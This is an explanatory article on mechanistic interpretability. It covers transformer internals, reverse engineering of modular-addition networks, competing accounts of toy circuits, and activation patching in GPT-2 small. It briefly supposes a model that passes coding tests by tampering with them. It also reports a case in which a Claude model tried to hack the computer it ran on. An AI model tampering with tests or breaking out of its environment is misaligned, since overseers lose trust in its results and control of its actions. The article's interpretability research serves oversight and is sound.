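# Mechanistic interpretability from toy algorithmic tasks to very large models with competing objectives

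## What is being explained, and how a toy network differs from a large model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts as well as its outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its constants, called parameters or weights, start out random, and a training program then adjusts them slightly over many steps until the outputs score well on some measure. People choose the measure, the data and the overall shape of the network, but not the individual weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Reading through a list of the weights is about as informative as reading a compiled program in binary.

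The approach developed through work on image classifiers. Barez and colleagues trace it through 2014 work by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, and then through the "Circuits" programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020. Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of one image classifier detected edges and the deeper layers responded to more complicated patterns. The approach then spread to language models and to toy tasks, which are small, fully specified problems on which researchers train a small network so that they can study it.

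Modular addition is the toy task that matters most for what follows. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 57 and 80 make 24. They reported that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm it learned. Nobody has produced a comparable account of a model behind a commercial chat assistant. How much of the method could apply to such a model depends on what the two kinds of network share, which is mainly the transformer architecture.

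### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer works on tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or, in the toy task, whole numbers. For each token the network looks up a vector, which is just a list of numbers. The input "57 80 =" has three tokens, and in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied each gets a vector of 128 numbers. These vectors are the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. If h₀ is the residual stream before a layer and h₁ the stream after it, then

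h₁ = h₀ + attention(h₀) + MLP(h₀ + attention(h₀)).

A deeper network repeats the step, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything that every layer has added along the way. Barez and colleagues give this as a main reason why transformers suit mechanistic analysis: a researcher can split the result into contributions from individual components. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models include and the toy network does not.)

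The attention term in the formula moves information between positions. The vector at "=" starts with no information about 57 or 80, and an attention head is a component that can bring that information there. The head computes three shorter vectors from each position's vector, called the query, key and value. It multiplies the query at "=" with the key at each position to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at "=". The toy network has four heads working in parallel.

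The MLP, or feed-forward layer, then works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result (in the toy network, negative numbers become zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons' activations, and the toy network has 512 neurons.

Finally, one more matrix turns the last position's vector into logits, the scores for each possible next token. The toy network computes 113 relevant logits, and it gets the sum right if the logit for 24 is the largest. In a language model, the logits become probabilities. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer.

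### Features, circuits and interventions

An activation is any number or vector that the network computes on a particular input. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents in its activations, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, so that the further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation predicts the property and changing it changes the behaviour associated with that property. They also caution that even if a direction can push a model towards refusing requests, the model may represent refusal in other places or forms.

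Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a small example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons have only three pairs, so the scheme gains nothing at that size, but a hundred neurons have 4,950 pairs. The drawback is interference, since cat and bread together activate all three neurons, exactly as cat and chair do. Sharing therefore works best for features that seldom occur together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it.

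A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The parts may be heads and layers, or features. Researchers test whether a part belongs to the circuit by interfering with that part.

To name the currency used in the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, a model needs an intermediate step, France, which the question never mentions. In an ablation, a researcher removes one part's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, and checks how the answer changes. If "euro" disappears, the part mattered, though the ablation alone doesn't show what it contributed. Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on a second question, about the country that contains the Great Wall, saves an activation and puts it into the first run. If the answer changes to the yuan, that activation carried information about the country.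 Astral Codex Ten describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers replaced France with a wrong country in Claude's activations, and the answer changed to match.

### What training rewards and what the network learns

A training objective is what training rewards. The modular-addition network has essentially one objective, which is to assign high probability to the correct remainder, though training also steadily pushes its weights to be small.

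Large models go through several training stages. The first, text prediction, uses by far the most data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of 688 billion parameters that used about 8.2 trillion of its 8.5 trillion training tokens, or 96%, for this stage. Most of the potential conflicts enter during the small remainder. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely, such as helpful, polite answers and refusals to assist with a crime. In reinforcement learning on tasks, a program scores attempts, for instance by whether a piece of code passes its tests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI said, in a statement carried by The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that it had improved its reinforcement learning and other parts of its training to raise performance across hundreds of application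 areas. Models also receive instructions after training. An operator, meaning a business that builds a product on the model, might restrict it to questions about cooking, and a user might ask about a tenancy agreement. Neither instruction changes the weights, but training has rewarded the model for following both kinds.

Competing objectives are objectives that favour different outputs on the same input. In Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, refusing harmful requests can compete with helping with defensive cybersecurity. According to company figures in the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the model refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on three standard tests. Mistral credits three extra weeks of reinforcement learning with improving the model's coding and defensive cybersecurity. The model scores 51% on an index of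 finding, reproducing and fixing software vulnerabilities. A request to reproduce a vulnerability can be ordinary defensive work or the first step of an attack, and it may be worded identically in both cases.

An internal objective is a representation or mechanism within the model that steers its outputs towards some result across many situations. It may differ from the training objective. Suppose training rewards code that passes its tests. One model might acquire a mechanism that favours correct code, while another might acquire one that favours passing by any means, including tampering with the tests. The two models behave alike and receive the same reward wherever correct code is the easiest way to pass. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process to produce capabilities, and that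 they almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

Even the toy network has a version of the problem. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised those perfectly but did poorly on the others, and it took around 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the others right. Two quite different mechanisms therefore satisfied the same reward, though calling either one an internal objective would stretch the term, because the network faces only one kind of situation. The researchers could easily detect the difference by testing the network on the other 70% of pairs. For a large model, nobody can list all the situations in which a hidden difference would show.

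### The gap in scale

The toy network has about 226,000 parameters. The input embeddings account for 114 × 128 of them, the three positions for 3 × 128, the attention heads for 4 × 4 × 128 × 32, the MLP for 2 × 128 × 512, and the output matrix for 113 × 128.

Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), but it isn't the largest model open to outside study. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 12 million times as many as the toy network. Moonshot released the weights in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so anyone with the hardware can inspect them.

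The raw ratio overstates the gap in one respect. Kimi K3, the model that Moonshot AI upgraded to make K3.1 Pro, splits its feed-forward computation among 896 blocks called experts and uses only 16 of them at a time. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model architecture, gives a figure of 104 billion parameters active at any one time, which is still about 460,000 times the size of the toy network. The same paper notes that layers in K3 can also draw on the residual streams of earlier layers through an attention score, so the simple running sum given above does not fully describe this model.

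The two networks differ even more in their number of possible inputs than in their number of parameters. The toy network has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and a laptop can run it on all of them. Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Even ten-token prompts are too many to test exhaustively, since an illustrative vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ of them.

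### What the toy task supplies

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as three steps: breaking a system into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. With a large model, researchers must first choose which of its many behaviours to explain. Each of the three steps is also harder because a large model lacks five conditions that the toy task provides.

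| Condition | Modular-addition network | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| A known correct algorithm | Arithmetic settles the right answer for every input | Most requests have no formula for the right answer |
| A finite input set | 12,769 pairs | No list that anyone could complete |
| One objective | The correct remainder | Text prediction, preferences, task rewards and instructions, which can conflict |
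| A network wholly devoted to the task | No other task for any part to serve | The same parts may serve many unrelated tasks |
| Affordable exhaustive checking | About 1.4 million logits cover every input | Samples only |

The first condition is weaker than it sounds, because researchers knew a correct way to add but not which way the network had found. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a person might use simple carries, whereas the network learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect. The mathematics needed to describe that strategy already existed, and researchers had an exact specification of the task from the start. No comparable specification exists for declining to write a phishing email.

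The fourth condition matters most in ablation experiments, which remove parts of a network. If removing a part of the toy network makes its answer wrong, that part was contributing to modular addition, because the network does nothing else. In a large model, the same result might mean that the ablation damaged the model's ability to process the question, or English in general.

The last condition determines what a test can prove. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. Running all 12,769 inputs of the toy network removes that limit, at least for the task itself. The limit remains for a large model, and it is one of the better reasons to look inside. However, the resulting explanations also need testing, and those tests also cover only a sample of inputs.

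### Five different goals

"Understanding" a model can mean several things, and they don't all require the missing conditions to the same degree.

- Complete reverse engineering aims to explain everything a network computes, as one might recover source code from a compiled program.
- Explaining one behaviour means finding the circuit that produces a particular kind of output on a particular kind of input.
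- Finding an undisclosed objective means discovering that a model's outputs tend towards some result that neither the model's own answers nor its developer's description reveals.
- Detecting a state means telling from the activations whether some property is present at a given moment, for example whether the model represents its situation as a test.
- Changing a behaviour means altering weights or activations so that the outputs change, with or without an explanation of why.

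Success at one of these does not automatically carry over to the next. Barez and colleagues stress that even a causally validated mechanism may not give reliable control over the behaviour. Astral Codex Ten describes a case in which Anthropic was testing its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. Researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these episodes, so they blocked them. The model became more aggressive, apparently because the same features had also been part of the computation that restrained it.

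## A complete explanation of one small network

Nanda and colleagues studied modular addition to explain grokking, which other researchers had first reported in 2022. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later, and quite suddenly, gets other inputs right. The training set had about 3,830 sums, and the network went through all of them at every training step.

Accuracy is a coarse measure, so most of the results below use the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over inputs. A network that gives all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of 4.73, and a perfect network has a loss of zero. The finished network had a loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the pairs outside its training set.

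### Addition as rotation

Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hand passes twelve and starts again. The network adds in much the same way, but on several dials at once, each with 113 marks. On dial k, each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a turn. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call its key frequencies.

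For example, 40 + 90 is 130, or 17 after subtracting 113. On dial 14, the number 40 is at 14 × 40 = 560 steps of 1/113 of a turn, which is four whole turns plus 108/113. Ignoring whole turns, 90 is at 17/113. The two positions add up to 125/113, or one whole turn plus 12/113, which is the position of 17 on the same dial.

The network has only vectors to work with, so it stores each position as a cosine and a sine. Writing w for 2πk/113, its embedding matrix turns a number n into cos(wn) and sin(wn) for each key frequency. At k = 14 these are 0.962 and −0.274 for 40, and 0.586 and 0.811 for 90. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs according to the school identities

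cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The first of these gives 0.962 × 0.586 + 0.274 × 0.811 = 0.786, which is the cosine of 12/113 of a turn.

Multiplication is the hard step, because a matrix can only scale numbers and add them. Attention can multiply inputs together, because a head multiplies each value by an attention weight, and both can depend on the inputs. The weight that each head puts on the first number is close to 0.5 plus a small wave in a minus the same wave in b. Two of the four heads multiply that weight by values that are waves of the same frequency, which produces terms such as cos(wa) cos(wb). The other two mainly amplify the embeddings. The MLP neurons compute further products, and most neurons work on a single frequency.

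The last step compares the result with each candidate answer c. A third identity, cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)), needs no new multiplication of activations, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can hold. Adding up the dials gives

logit(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where αₖ is the weight on frequency k. For the correct answer, 40 + 90 − 17 = 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. The table shows what happens at two wrong answers, with all five weights set to 1 for simplicity.

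| Frequency k | c = 17 (correct) | c = 18 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

So 18 is easy to reject, although it is only one away from 17. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, each 16 away from 17, and their totals are only about half that of the correct answer.

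A single dial would be much less reliable. The answer 25 is eight away from the correct answer, and on dial 14 a gap of eight covers 112/113 of a turn, so 25 would score 0.998 while the correct answer scores 1. On dial 35, 25 would score −0.990. With several dials, the waves all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel everywhere else.

### How good is the evidence?

Nanda and colleagues first noticed periodic structure in the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves with 56 possible frequencies. The embedding matrix had noticeable components at only six of these frequencies, and later parts of the network used five. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, reproduced the matrix that maps neurons to logits, with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's size.

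If the explanation is right, the trigonometric identities also imply that the combination of neurons feeding the frequency-14 cosine should contain cos(wa) cos(wb) and sin(wa) sin(wb) in equal amounts with opposite signs. The measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. Results for the other frequencies were similar, and the predicted wave accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in each case.

Regularities like these could be a by-product of something else, so the researchers used ablations to test whether the network relied on them. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%, so those frequencies were slightly harmful. In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from simple formulas in sines and cosines. The loss rose by 3% and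 accuracy stayed the same.

These results also show the limits of the description "fully reverse engineered". The other 79 neurons didn't fit the formulas well enough to meet the researchers' threshold, and the five-cosine formula leaves about 5% of the variation in the logits unexplained. These gaps hardly matter for the task, but they mean that the explanation covers how the network adds and not every number in it.

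The explanation also accounts for the odd training curve. Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures that track the hidden mechanism while accuracy stays flat. Restricted loss uses only the key frequencies, so it shows how well the rotation method would do alone. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed, so it shows how well memorisation would do alone.

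Up to about step 1,400, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, as expected if the network was only memorising. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, accuracy outside the training set barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the rotation circuit was already replacing the memorised answers. That accuracy improved suddenly between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the remaining memorisation.

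Weight decay, a steady pressure towards small weights, drove the grokking. Adding by rotation needs less total weight than memorising thousands of sums, and a network trained without weight decay never grokked. The amount of training data also mattered. The network generalised at once when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, but with 20% or less it still had not generalised after 40,000 steps. A sudden change in behaviour can therefore follow a long, gradual change inside the network. Researchers had to know the mechanism already to devise the measures that revealed this gradual change.

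### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with other random starting weights, other primes and a second layer. The frequencies differed from run to run. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. But they reported that every network trained with weight decay that learned to generalise used some version of the same algorithm.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues soon found a counterexample to that generalisation. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), they trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. They also trained a version whose attention weights were the same for every input, so attention could no longer multiply anything. This version solved the task equally well by a different method, which they call the Pizza.

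An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. The midpoints between 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all lie on one straight line through the centre. Each of these pairs adds up to 4 modulo 12, and pairs with a different sum have their midpoints on a different line. A network can therefore find the sum by averaging the two input vectors, which requires no multiplication, and working out which line the average is on. The second step needs absolute values, which neurons that turn negative numbers into zero can easily produce, since |x| is the positive part of x plus the positive part of −x.

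The method has a weak spot. The numbers 11 and 5 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 12 and 6, which have a different sum. In the formula for the logits this appears as an extra factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

If a Pizza network used the frequencies from the earlier example, the extra factor for 40 + 90 would be 0.82 on dial 14 but only 0.04 on dial 35, where the two numbers are almost opposite. Using several dials helps because a pair with a small factor on one dial can have a larger factor on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one dial of their Pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. Their Clock network got every sum right with three.

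The extra factor distinguishes the two methods. On isolated dials, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Ablating the key frequencies would have been much less informative, because both methods depend on a few frequencies and fail without them.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the normal attention they left in place. The networks switched rather sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. These two methods don't cover every network. Only 34% of the one-layer networks they trained, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met their test for lying on circles. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left those methods for later work.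 These results don't refute the account of the original network, but they show that explaining one network is poor evidence about how another works, even when both solve the same small problem perfectly.

### Two explanations of the same networks

The dispute over permutations is more troubling, because two teams studied the same kind of network with the same set-up and disagreed about how it works. A permutation is a reordering, and five objects have 120 of them. Doing one permutation after another gives a third, which the network has to identify. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of combining rule a group, and the numbers from 0 to 112 under modular addition are another example.

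*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the rotation method to any finite group. Representation theory assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them gives the identities above. For permutations they can be larger, such as 4 × 4. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with each candidate answer using the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the correct answer.

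The evidence resembled that for modular addition. Two quantities from the theory accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the component of the neurons that represents the matrix product raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that are noise under the theory did not raise the loss.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the networks and found no sign that they multiply matrices, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. The input to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, depending on which coset a permutation belonged to. A coset is a particular kind of subset, such as all the permutations that put object 5 in first place.

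A typical neuron adds one number from the first permutation to one from the second. The sum is zero if and only if the combined permutation puts a certain object in a certain place. The neuron responds only when the sum is positive, so other neurons with reversed signs cover the cases where it is negative. Twenty-five facts of the form "object 3 is not in place 2" are enough to identify any ordering of five objects.

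Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks by changing them in ways that should have specific effects. If the cancellation matters, reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution should ruin the network, and reversing both should change nothing. Accuracy was 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. They also replaced the neurons' usual function with the absolute value, which should turn each neuron into a cleaner switch, and the loss went down. The matrix account does not predict that a network would work better with a function it had never trained with.

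They argue that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. The logits follow the traces of the matrices, but they would also do so if the network were counting the cosets shared by the right answer and a candidate, because the team proved that the two quantities are correlated. The ablations also fit both accounts. On balance, the coset account is better supported because the team tested predictions on which the two theories differ. Whether a large model's mechanism can be identified by such tests is covered later, in the discussion of testing explanations.

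Some of the original paper's conclusions don't depend on who is right about the mechanism. Chughtai and colleagues asked whether different networks learn the same things, and distinguished two versions of that idea. Under strong universality, networks trained in similar ways end up with the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they share general principles, but the details are more or less arbitrary. Fifty networks with identical data and architecture differed in which representations they used and how many, so the researchers rejected the strong version and accepted the weak one.

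*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind the variants. Finding one is difficult because networks differ even on this one task. In earlier results that the paper reviews, one-layer MLP networks used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

### Multiplication and the choice of coordinates

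For some time, the method that worked for modular addition did not work for modular multiplication. The networks learned the task and grokked as before, but a Fourier transform of their weights showed a dense mixture of frequencies rather than the few sharp peaks seen with addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) concluded that exact circuit analysis would be challenging for other modular operations, since not all of them have known algorithms, and proposed statistical measures of the frequencies instead.

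According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mess came from the analysis, not the network. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of some fixed base, and the exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The paper found that a network trained modulo 113 was doing clock arithmetic on these exponents. Under a Fourier transform suited to multiplication, its embeddings became sparse and its neurons fell into clean groups by frequency.

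This is encouraging, because a network that had looked uninterpretable turned out to have a simple mechanism. But large models may be harder to explain. For this network, researchers could use coordinates that number theorists had worked out long ago. A language model's representation of a user's intentions may be just as orderly, but researchers have no standard transform to try on it.

### Are toy tasks worth studying?

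The best argument from results concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Neel Nanda" occurred earlier in a text and "Neel" has just occurred again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Nanda" and makes it a more likely next word. In an interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda recalls that he and his colleagues discovered these heads in a two-layer model with no MLP layers. The finding, as well as the method, carried over to larger models. They then found induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Nanda later checked one with 70 billion.

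That kind of case is weaker for modular addition, and its defenders usually stress that small tasks take little compute, let more people contribute, and isolate one difficulty at a time. Biologists study mice for similar reasons, although many treatments that work in mice fail in people. If a method can't explain a network with a known task and a complete list of inputs, researchers have little reason to trust it on a chatbot. And they can discard methods that turn out to work only at small scale.

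Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. He argues that toy problems, hand-picked models and tasks, and a lack of scalability have helped make mechanistic interpretability relatively unproductive. He had set the field two toy challenges himself, and wrote that future ones should not be toys. The worry is that if researchers win recognition for completely explaining tiny networks, they will get better at whatever produces those explanations, which so far has been a skilled person recognising familiar mathematics. Discarding methods that don't scale would solve this problem only if someone tests the methods on large models.

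The work on these networks gives Casper a good deal of support. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this one task. Stander and colleagues could identify what each neuron responded to by trying every possible subgroup (156 for five objects and 1,455 for six), but no one has such a list for the concepts in a language model.

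But the permutation dispute is also the strongest argument for studying toy networks. Two competent teams reached incompatible conclusions, and the second could show where the first had probably gone wrong because the networks were small enough to test on every input. A similar mistake about a large model might go unnoticed for years. Toy networks are useful for finding out how often plausible explanations are wrong, even if the particular techniques don't carry over to larger models.

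Nanda's position is closer to Casper's than one might expect. In an interview with The Inside View, he criticises people who build elegant theories on toy models and never check them against real models, which he describes as "messy and ugly and cursed". Checking is hard because a real language model does thousands of things at once, and a researcher first has to separate one of them from the rest.

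## Isolating one behaviour in a language model

To isolate one behaviour, researchers choose a type of prompt on which the model reliably performs a narrow task with a clear right answer. For instance, given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the early OpenAI model GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure. Researchers collect prompts that produce the behaviour, choose a number that measures it, and decide what counts as a part of the model, such as an attention head or a single neuron. They then run experiments to remove every part the behaviour doesn't need. The remaining parts are the circuit.

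Explaining one behaviour is a much smaller goal than the one researchers pursued with modular addition. Conmy and colleagues say that explaining what a language model does on all its inputs is intractable for now. But choosing the prompts restores one advantage of the toy task, which is that researchers know the right answer.

### Swapping one activation

A good example is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. They measure a model's performance by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A difference of 2 means that "Mary" is about 7.4 times as likely as "John" to be the next word, because e² ≈ 7.4.

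Activation patching then takes four steps.

1. Run the model on this clean prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on an altered prompt with the same grammar but without the crucial information, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", and save the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one head at the last word, with the saved one. The model recomputes everything that depends on it.
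4. Record the new logit difference and subtract the old one.

If D is the logit difference and n is the part under test, then

effect(n) = D(clean prompt, with n set to its value on the altered prompt) − D(clean prompt).

If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1.0, the effect is −2.5. Researchers average this over many pairs of prompts.

The choice of altered prompt determines what the experiment can find. If the altered prompt were "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", it would also repeat a name. A head that only detects that some name has occurred twice would do much the same on both prompts, so swapping its output would change little and the experiment would not reveal its role. Using three different names in the altered prompt avoids this problem.

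Researchers can also swap in the other direction, putting a clean activation into the altered run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that a drop in performance when an altered activation goes into the clean run indicates that the part is necessary. Putting a clean activation into the altered run measures how much of the answer the part can restore. The two swaps may identify different parts.

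### Twenty-six heads for one sentence pattern

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, about 500 times as many as the modular-addition network, and 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested it on indirect object identification with sentences built from 15 templates and random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

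The team worked backwards from the output. Ordinary patching mixes a head's direct effect with its influence through later heads, so they devised a variant called path patching, which holds all the other heads at their clean values while the swapped activation acts on a chosen target. With the logits as the target, three heads strongly favoured the right name. On average, these "name movers" put 59% of their attention on that name. To check that they copy whatever they attend to, the team passed the vectors for various names through each head's matrices. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

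The next step was to find what determines where the name movers attend, and then to keep tracing back towards the input. The finished circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
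| Induction | 4 | Supply the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Together they carry out a simple algorithm: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. (The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.)

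The account of the S-inhibition heads comes closest to the precision of the toy work. These heads could be passing on "avoid the name John" or "avoid the name in that position", so the team built prompts that changed one signal without the other. Randomising the name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position lowered it to −0.99, so the model now gave John a higher logit than the correct name. Across six combinations, the logit difference was roughly 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, a random or the reversed name. The position therefore matters more than the name, but the team could not determine exactly how the model represents it.

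### Backup heads

To check whether they had missed other heads doing the same job, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, most of which had contributed little before, were now writing the right name to the output. The team suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but did not test this.

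Backup heads make ablation a less reliable test of whether a component matters. Removing a key frequency from the modular-addition network clearly hurt its performance. In GPT-2 small, a researcher could remove the three heads that do most of the copying, see almost no change, and wrongly conclude that they were irrelevant.

The team judged their circuit by three criteria of their own, including faithfulness and minimality. A circuit is faithful if it performs as well alone as the whole model does. When the team held every head outside the circuit at an average value, the logit difference was 87% of the original. A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed, and removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of its original value in some suitable test.

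The circuit did worse on completeness, the criterion that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have the same effect on both. It passed when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit's and the model's scores differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

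Faithfulness alone would not have revealed this, because a simpler but less complete circuit scored better on it. That circuit, which left out the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46.

The explanation did yield a useful prediction. If the model drops whichever name occurs twice, repeating both names should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before the last sentence, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without it. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. They also left the MLP layers out of the analysis, although the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first.

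### Billions of parts to test

Testing one part on one pair of prompts takes one forward pass (a single run of the model), so testing k parts on n pairs takes on the order of n × k passes (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). The table gives the number of passes for a single pair in GPT-2 small and in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind.

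| Parts tested separately | GPT-2 small, 15 tokens | Chinchilla, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 5,120 |
| Heads at each position | 2,160 | 5.2 million |
| Neurons at each position | 553,000 | 2.7 billion |

At an assumed ten passes a second, running the last number of passes would take more than eight years for one pair and more than 800 years for a hundred pairs.

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by using calculus. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give the estimate as

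effect(n) ≈ (n on the altered prompt − n on the clean prompt) · (gradient of the measure with respect to n).

The gradient is the rate at which the measure changes as the activation starts to move. A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all parts at once. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore replace billions of runs.

The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly, which it often doesn't. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and a score of 8 puts 99.97% of it on the first. The altered prompt lowers the score to −2, which leaves 12% on that word. Attention barely changes with the score near 8, so the estimated fall is 0.3 percentage points, but the true fall is 88. An important part can also have an estimated effect close to zero because its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is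 +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01.

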